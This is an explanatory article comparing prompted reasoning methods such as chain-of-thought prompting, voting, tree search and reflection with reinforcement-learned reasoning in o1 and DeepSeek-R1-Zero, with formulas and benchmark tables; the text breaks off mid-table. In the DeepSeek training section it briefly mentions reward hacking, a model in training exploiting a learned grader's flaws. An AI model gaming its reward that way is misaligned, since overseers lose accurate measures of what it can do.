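# Prompted reasoning and reinforcement-learned reasoning: how large each gain was, and whether one could predict the other

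## What is being compared, and how is a gain in reasoning measured?

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. Researchers have improved these models' reasoning in two ways. Between 2022 and 2024, much of the work left the model unchanged and studied what to ask it, how many answers to generate and which answer to keep. From September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its model o1, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers.

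Suppose that in mid-2024 an evaluator, who tests what AI systems can do and whether they are dangerous, has a chat model and the best program then available for getting good reasoning out of it. She can measure the score of the two together, and she wants to know whether it predicts how the same model will perform once its developer has trained it to reason. If it does, she has early evidence about a system that does not exist yet, rather than a result that describes only the system she tested.

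### The models and the scaffold

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it often does not answer a question put to it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions. Developers turn a base model into a chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training it further to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers.

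Prompted reasoning methods improve a model's reasoning without changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for intermediate steps, or shows worked examples that contain them, so that the model writes out its working before it answers. Self-consistency samples many such chains and returns the most common final answer. In tree search, a program has the model propose several next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues from the most promising ones. In reflection, the model criticises its own attempt and uses the criticism to write a new one. In the theoretical analysis of *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a modest number of revisions can solve problems on which a fresh attempt almost never succeeds, provided that the criticism reliably locates the early mistake. Without such criticism, looking back at past attempts gives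 no lasting advantage over drawing new ones.

A scaffold is the program that carries out such a method. It decides what to ask the model, how often, with which tools, and which output to keep. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, write A[M] for a scaffold A around a model M. The model stays fixed, while the scaffold stores results between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. The evaluator measures A[M], but she wants to know about M′, a model with different weights that may need no scaffold.

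Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns M into M′. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the reasoning by hand.

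Developers can start this training from a base model or from one that already follows instructions, and the choice affects how large the gain looks. Yue and colleagues use base models for mathematics and mostly instruction-tuned models for code. They observe that base models often return badly formatted or nonsensical text when the prompt contains no worked examples. Part of a "reasoning gain" over a base model may therefore come from answering in the requested form more often. Instruction-tuned models have less room for this kind of improvement.

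### One attempt and many attempts

The plainest measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because sampling involves chance, evaluators usually average it over several attempts per problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and so

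pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For those probabilities, the formula gives the following.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
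| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Extra attempts greatly improve the pass rate on the two harder problems but don't change it on the easy one. Applying the formula to the average pass@1 in the bottom row, 36%, would give a pass@10 of about 99%, but the true figure is 63%. The formula applies to each problem separately, so the result for a whole test depends on how difficulty is spread across its problems.

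In practice p is unknown, so evaluators draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 50%. Treating the observed 10% as p gives 41%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Both calculations require independent attempts, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) makes explicit. A score after five rounds of reflection is therefore not a pass@5, because each revision follows from the one before.

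A user normally wants one answer rather than k. Majority vote returns the most frequent answer, and best-of-N returns whichever of N attempts a scoring model or rule rates highest. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of samples on a problem are right and the wrong ones are spread over dozens of different answers, a large vote will almost always be correct. But if half of all samples share the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong, and the score on that problem falls from 30% to nearly zero.

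### Coverage and selection

Pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Selection means picking out a correct sample. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows that coverage can be far higher than the share of problems solved after selection. The study drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 128 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The selection methods tested included majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers), and the largest improvement from any of them over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

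The same gap appears in code. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues had tuned further on standalone functions solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample. Generating 100 samples and choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised this to 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 passed the tests gave 77.5%. A programmer who wants a single suggestion for a function that has no tests yet can't reach that last figure. Where a proof checker or a good set of tests exists, correct samples are easy to pick out, so coverage becomes performance that a user can actually get. For ordinary word problems in mathematics, coverage remains the hypothetical score of a perfect judge.

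Guessing can also inflate coverage. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve about 23% of its problems at pass@256. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. On AIME it had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing does not seem to explain most of that coverage, though the AIME sample is tiny.

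### The size of a gain

The same scaffold can look weak or impressive depending on the scale used to measure its gain, and no single scale is the correct one. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is 5 percentage points and a rise from 20% to 60% is 40, but both halve the error rate. The odds, or ratio of successes to failures, rise by a factor of about 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. Percentage points also favour weak starting models, which have more errors to remove. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a study of scaffolds that strong models build for weaker ones, reports that scaffolding helps most where the weaker model leaves correctable errors, and that with stronger models it risks breaking answers that were already right. Gains can also be compared by converting each one into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it, called the compute-equivalent gain.

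For comparing a scaffold with reinforcement learning on the same test, the most direct measure is the share of the gain recovered:

share = (scaffold − start) / (reinforcement-trained − start).

Suppose a chat model scores 20%, the same model in a scaffold scores 35%, and the model after reinforcement learning scores 70%. The scaffold adds 15 points and training adds 50, so the scaffold's share of the training gain is 15/50, or 30%. The share is 0 if the scaffold adds nothing and 1 if it matches training, but it can also be negative or greater than 1. Burns and colleagues used a ratio of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", to express how much of a strong model's ability remains when a weaker model supplies its training labels.

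*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, raised it to 13.23%, an improvement equal to 35% of the gain from training. But the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% from one run to another. That spread is more than a fifth of the gain from training, so small differences between shares mean little.

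The share also depends on how many attempts each model is allowed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues' base model scored 9.79% in one attempt and 26.67% by majority vote over 16. The trained model scored 22.92% in one attempt, so voting recovered 129% of the gain from training. With majority voting, the trained model scored 33.33%, which lowers the share to 72%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2023, the base model scored very slightly lower with voting than in a single attempt, so the share is negative. A share therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the number of problems.

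### What a stand-in could provide

An evaluator who uses a scaffolded model as a stand-in for a trained one might want to predict a specific score after training. The share of the training gain that the scaffold recovers can be calculated only once the trained model exists. To use it for prediction, she would need the share to be stable enough across earlier models and tasks to apply to the next one. The predicted score depends heavily on this share. If a model scores 20% at the start and 35% with the scaffold, a share of 60% implies a trained score of 45%, and a share of 25% implies 80%.

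She would also have to choose the scaffold and its budget in advance. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the method of generating answers from the measure used to score them, and warn that in a large enough grid of methods and budgets, some combination will match the trained model's score by accident. So they look for a simple rule that links the matches across budgets, but they do not offer it as a general predictor of scores after training.

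An upper bound requires less precision, since it only has to be a score that the trained model does not exceed. A scaffolded score directly shows only what one system can already do, so using it as a ceiling on another system needs an argument. One argument is that the scaffold makes many calls and the trained model only one. In a case that fits this argument, Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that made 85 calls per problem and scored 43.6% on competition mathematics, while the same model, trained on transcripts of those runs, levelled off near 36% in a single pass. But that model was trained to imitate the scaffold, and reinforcement learning is not limited to what the scaffold did. In the invented example above, the trained score of 70% exceeds the ceiling of 35%, and would still exceed it if the evaluator had added a safety margin of 20 points for later improvements.

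Coverage gives a higher ceiling. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a proxy for the most that reinforcement learning could achieve at pass@1, but this ceiling rises with the number of samples. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. A bound of 98% may well be correct, but it is almost useless to an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities.

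A ranking of which tasks will improve most could be useful even if the predicted sizes are badly wrong. If a scaffold raises mathematics scores by 12 points and programming scores by 4, and training later raises them by 40 and 30, the scaffold ranked the tasks correctly. But its gain was 30% of the training gain in mathematics and 13% in programming, so no single multiplier fits both. Guessing would order two tasks correctly half the time, so a serious test needs many tasks. It also needs a scale chosen in advance, because the ranking can depend on it. A rise from 20% to 60% is much larger in points than a rise from 90% to 95%, but both remove half of the errors.

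## How much did prompting, voting, tree search and reflection add?

Researchers introduced the main prompted reasoning methods between January 2022 and May 2023 and tested them on PaLM, GPT-3 and the first GPT-4. Later systems have overtaken these models, so the scores in this section don't reflect current performance. An evaluator choosing a scaffold in mid-2024 would have had access to these results.

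### Chain-of-thought prompting

Before 2022, people commonly prompted a language model with a few example questions, each with only its final answer, followed by the question they wanted answered. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead wrote step-by-step solutions to eight word problems and placed all eight before each test question. The model then wrote out its own steps before answering.

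On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, putting worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. Without extra training, the same method raised GPT-3's score from 15.6% to 46.9% and Codex's from 19.7% to 63.1%.

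Wei and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gain on LaMDA, a Google model that scored 6.5% without written steps and 14.3% with them. One was that the model gained simply from producing more text, and so doing more computation, before it answered. But when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it scored 6.4%. Another was that the worked examples only helped it recall relevant knowledge, but it scored 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. On these problems, LaMDA did better only when it wrote the steps in words before answering.

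Chain-of-thought prompting did little for small models. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, while the 62-billion-parameter one rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. The method also did little for easy problems. On questions that need only one arithmetic operation, the largest PaLM stayed at 94.1% and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

The wording of the examples mattered too. LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%, depending on who wrote the examples and in what style. In a side experiment on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write worked examples that got the model to succeed, but with a third researcher's examples it solved the task perfectly. An evaluator who had seen only the failed attempts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

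Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. To get the final answer, they fed the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". A later version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simpler word problems that need several steps. With eight worked examples, the same model scored 48.7% on GSM8K, so the single sentence gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the examples gave over the question alone.

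One of the largest gains in that study came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% when the model was prompted to reason. But when Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer with the plain phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. With the same phrase, reasoning still raised the GSM8K score from 12.5% to 40.5%, almost as large a gain as before.

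Outside mathematics and symbol manipulation, the results were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Wei and colleagues' worked examples lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. Sprague and colleagues (2024) compared many tasks and models in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* and found that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and much less elsewhere.

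### Voting over many chains

In these first experiments, the model produced one chain per question, always choosing the most likely next word, and a single early mistake could make the final answer wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the worked examples but sampled 40 chains with some randomness and took a majority vote over the final answers.

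Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop can sell if it buys 12 boxes of 8 and 10 of the pencils are broken. The correct answer is 96 − 10 = 86. Of ten sampled chains, four reach 86. Three don't subtract the broken pencils and get 96, two miscalculate 12 × 8 as 94 and get 84, and one adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them and gets 10. The vote returns 86, the most common answer, although six of the ten chains are wrong.

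If five chains had left out the broken pencils, the vote would have returned 96. As the number of samples grows, the voting score approaches the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

Voting added a lot on GSM8K, where it raised PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% and Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, PaLM rose from 35.8% to 48.3%. UL2, a much weaker model, only rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Each of these gains required sampling 40 reasoning chains per question. Voting also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't choose among 40 different proofs or essays.

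Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% this way, against 74.4% with equal votes. The model gave nearly the same probability to correct and incorrect chains, so the probabilities did not help in choosing between them.

### Tree search

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 assess unfinished answers, whereas voting compares finished ones. Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

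1. GPT-4 proposes possible first operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 judges for each proposal whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three such judgements per proposal.
3. The program keeps the five most promising positions and drops the rest.
4. The program repeats these steps twice more, until one number is left.

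On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly, 4.0% with a chain of thought, and 9.0% with a vote over 100 chains. The tree search solved 74%, and still solved 45% when it kept only the best position at each step.

Comparing 4% with 74% overstates the gain from tree search. Anyone can check a proposed solution to the Game of 24 with a calculator, so a user could also sample many chains and keep one that works. Sampling 100 chains per game would have solved 49%, 25 points less than tree search. The search also took a lot of compute. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 positions per game and called the model four times for each, or about 280 calls in all.

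The puzzle also suits search unusually well. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000. A model is unlikely to find a solution among that many by luck, but an ordinary computer program could try them all almost instantly. A solution takes only three operations, and dead ends are often easy to recognise. For example, if the numbers left are 1, 2 and 3, they are too small to make 24. The first operation matters a great deal, since Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts could no longer reach 24 after it.

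On ordinary benchmarks, tree search added much less. Yao and colleagues built a simpler version in which GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five solutions from it and voted again. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 51% answering directly, 86% with a chain of thought and 90% with this search. On StrategyQA, it scored 82% with a chain of thought and 83% with the search. The full search was also less effective with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

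Yao and colleagues' third test, on 5×5 crosswords, revealed a weakness in the judging step. The search raised the share of correct words from 15.6% to 60% and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words and judged correct entries impossible, so the program abandoned branches that led to the solution. With this pruning turned off, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, including three it had missed with pruning on. It submitted only one of those four solutions, because its rule for choosing a final board did not select the other three.

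### Reflection and self-correction

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets a model learn from failed attempts without changing its weights. The model attempts a task, and an evaluator, which may be a program or another call to a model, judges the result. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold adds the note to the next prompt, keeping at most the last three notes, and the model tries again until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the scaffold stops.

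With this loop, the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. In AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the loop completed 130 of 134 tasks within twelve attempts, 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflection. On HotPotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, the score rose by 20 points.

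How well these results measure self-correction depends on what information the evaluator had. For the programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and the scaffold ran the code against them. The tests could be wrong, but running them gave the model information it had not produced itself. In AlfWorld, the simulation signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule caught agents that kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. On HotPotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the reference answer, which a user with a new question would not have, and let the model retry only the questions it had got wrong.

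The HotPotQA setup also meant that the score could rise but never fall. For example, a model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly might, when revising, repair 5 of the 25 wrong answers and spoil 8 of the 75 right ones. Its score would rise to 80 if the scaffold could identify the wrong answers and sent back only those, but would fall to 72 if the model had to revise every answer.

The notes themselves contributed to the gain. Shinn and colleagues also gave the agents without reflection more attempts, and those agents solved none of the questions they had failed at first. In a separate comparison, the written notes improved the score by 8 points more than just showing the model its previous attempt.

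*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) removed the outside signal, so the model had only its own criticism to work from. This helped much more with open-ended writing than with mathematical word problems, where it made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they asked GPT-4 to write a coherent passage ending in four given sentences. Repeated revision raised the average coherence rating of its passages from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10.

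Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that, without outside feedback, the models they studied did not improve their answers to reasoning problems by revising them, and sometimes made them worse. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The HotPotQA result therefore cannot be read as a measure of how well a model can find its own mistakes. The criticism does not apply to loops that run code or use some other real check.

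### Were the gains modest?

The table sets the main results side by side. The last column gives the share of the original errors that each method removed.

| Method and model | Test | Before | After | Change in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, PaLM | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | 48% |
| "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 | 34% |
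| Vote over 40 chains, PaLM | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | +17.9 | 41% |
| Tree search, GPT-4 | Game of 24 | 4% | 74% | +70 | 73% |
| Tree search, GPT-4 | GSM8K | 86% | 90% | +4 | 29% |
| Reflexion, compared with GPT-4 | HumanEval | 80% | 91% | +11 | 55% |
| Worked examples, GPT-3 | CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 73.5% | −6.0 | none (29% more errors) |

The gain on grade-school arithmetic was large. Worked examples and voting together raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 74.4%, removing more than two-thirds of its errors without further training.

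Most of that improvement came from getting the model to write out its working. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, chain of thought added 35 points, and tree search added another 4. By 2024, chat models usually wrote out their working without being asked, so our evaluator's starting score would already include most of the chain-of-thought gain. Her scaffold would add only the smaller gains from methods like tree search.

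On competition mathematics the gains were usually smaller, though the evidence is thinner and less consistent. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method in which one model suggests ideas for a problem, such as "use a tree diagram", and another writes solutions that follow them. The method had looked better than plain repeated sampling in the original comparison, which used settings that made the plain samples very similar to one another. With more variety allowed in both conditions, the method's effect on pass@50 ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.1 across 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, tested on 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

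Plain sampling already achieved a pass@50 of between 89.2% and 96.2% there, which left little room for improvement. Labiad and colleagues therefore built a harder set for each model from problems that the model had failed in all 100 attempts, and asked for up to ten ideas at once. Asking for ideas this way raised pass@50 by as much as 9.7 points, from 11.0% to 20.7%. A Llama model gained 0.9 points on its own hard set. All of these figures measure coverage, not the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

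In the results of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, voting greatly improved a small base model's score on the 2025 AIME but did not improve its score on the 2023 AIME. Each contest has only 30 problems, so neither result can establish a typical gain. But the 2025 gain is large enough to be evidence against a general rule that prompted methods fail on competition mathematics.

### Why the gains stall on hard problems

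Long solutions give a model more chances to go wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, and the model never repairs a mistake, a solution of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a five-step solution succeeds 77% of the time, a 20-step solution 36%, and a 50-step solution 8%. Chain-of-thought prompting makes individual steps easier, but the chance of success still falls with each added step.

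Wei and colleagues found a similar decline when they asked PaLM to join the last letters of the words in a name, after showing it examples with two-word names. It was almost always right on two-word names, but right on 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Part of the drop may be due to these names being longer than any in the examples.

Many of the mistakes are also hard to fix from outside the model. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that led to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right apart from a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% contained serious errors of understanding or coherence. Giving PaLM a calculator for the arithmetic in its chains raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

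A model that misunderstands a problem is also likely to misunderstand it when it tries again, so the resulting wrong answer can win a majority vote, unlike those from scattered slips. This may partly explain why voting gained so little from thousands of extra samples in Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment.

Tree search and reflection could in principle avoid both difficulties, because they can stop a bad line of reasoning before it is finished. But they depend on the model's ability to judge its own partial work, and the crosswords showed how that can fail. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* derives how good this judgement has to be. It treats reasoning as a path through a tree, with at most n steps and at most W possible continuations at each. After every failed attempt, the model attributes the failure to one step, and the odds of taking that step again in the next attempt fall by a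 fixed factor.

When the criticism identifies the first wrong step, the model becomes less likely to try any continuation of that step. The number of attempts needed then grows roughly in proportion to n × W, the number of steps times the number of options at each. If a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, and the model chooses correctly half the time, independent attempts succeed about once in a million, whereas n × W is only 40. The real number of attempts would be well above 40, because the full bound also depends on how often the criticism finds the first error and how strongly the model reacts to it. But the number of attempts would not double with every additional step, as it does when attempts are independent.

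It is enough for the criticism to identify the first error with reasonable probability once the model has made the same mistake several times. Criticism that identifies errors only in the second half of an n-step solution is almost useless, because the chance of a correct first step does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts. That is about a thousand attempts for 20 steps and a million for 40. Praise for a wrong step lowers the chance of solving the problem if it makes the model more likely to repeat that step.

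These results come from an idealised setting in which the correct next step always has at least some minimum probability and the language model never resumes from a partial solution it has already rejected. Under these assumptions, the gain from reflection depends less on how many times the model revises than on whether it can find its first mistake. If training improves its ability to find that mistake, testing the untrained model in a reflection loop will understate what the same loop could do after training.

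## How much did reinforcement learning add, and where?

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can improve the judgement that tree search and reflection rely on. OpenAI reported the first results for o1 in September 2024 but published little about the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in much more detail.

### The training loop

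DeepSeek's simplest reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a training loop with four parts.

1. The training program picks 32 questions with known answers or automatic tests.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against test cases. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.
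4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the correct solutions and less likely to write the others.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

The reinforcement learning loop needs a reliable way to check answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that mathematics and code suit this kind of training because their answers can be verified, whereas people's preferences about text are subjective. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, since a model in training can learn to exploit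 the grader's flaws (reward hacking).

The algorithm that adjusts the weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If solution i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two correct solutions and lowers that of the other six. Repeating the calculation for other outcomes shows how the size of the advantages depends on the problem's difficulty.

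| Correct solutions out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success only 15% of the time. The method therefore works best on problems the starting model can already solve sometimes. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can also produce abilities the starting model lacked.

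The advantage applies to the whole solution, so training also makes a mistaken step more likely if the final answer is right. But habits that often lead to correct answers, such as checking a calculation, appear more often in rewarded solutions, so training makes them more common. The full formula limits how much a single update can gain from changing a solution's probability, and it penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

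### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and its early release, o1-preview, with the chat model GPT-4o. The tests included AIME, Codeforces-style programming contests, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test and measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
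| AIME 2024, vote over 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 samples | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces rating, ten submissions allowed | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

With one attempt per problem, o1 solved eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which solved 9.3%. OpenAI raised o1's score to 93% by drawing 1,000 samples per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. Comparing that score with GPT-4o's would overstate the gain from training, because the extra samples and the scoring function also contributed.

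On Codeforces, GPT-4o rated higher than 11% of human competitors, and o1 higher than 89%. The gain on GPQA varied widely by subject. In single attempts, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics and 25 higher in chemistry, but only 8 higher in biology.

These results cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed by itself. OpenAI does not name o1's base model in its account, so o1 may differ in other ways from the model it was compared with. OpenAI also generally gave o1 the largest thinking budget available. It reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it plotted accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further improvement required multiplying the compute.

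### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, before and after

R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is public. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to that model. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes its training as alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected answers.

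At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, from January 2025, gave a single-attempt score of 71.0% at the end of training. The version published in *Nature* later that year gave 77.9%, according to Nature Asia's summary. The gain from training is therefore 55 or 62 points, depending on the version. Majority voting raised the final score to 86.7% in both versions.

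DeepSeek also made a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, 39 points below R1-Zero. That gap is much smaller than R1-Zero's gain over the base model, and it is closer to the gain our evaluator wants to predict, because she starts from a chat model.

Reinforcement learning helped most on hard problems, where prompted methods tended to stall. Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on the MATH dataset, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%.

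R1-Zero's solutions also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then became common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek had told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but had not told it to look for mistakes.

Some of the improvement came from letting the model write longer solutions. At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Solution length and accuracy both then jumped. So even in this comparison, the model's weights were not the only thing that changed.

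The base model's training data might also have included the test problems, since it runs to July 2024 and AIME 2024 took place before then. DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with the test material, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check because it appeared after training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and 2.0 for GPT-4o. R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 53 percentage points on this contest and by 41 on the 2024 one, so memorised answers cannot explain most of its lead.

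Another possibility is that the base model had already learned to reason at length from other models. DeepSeek found that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it had not added any on purpose. It therefore ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning thus worked without examples of o1's reasoning, although the gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's.

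### Where the gains were small

DeepSeek's results on other tests show how uneven the effect was. The table compares R1-Zero with the chat model from the same base.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese competition mathematics | 43.2 | 88.1 | +44.9 |
| AIME 2024 | American competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | +38.7 |
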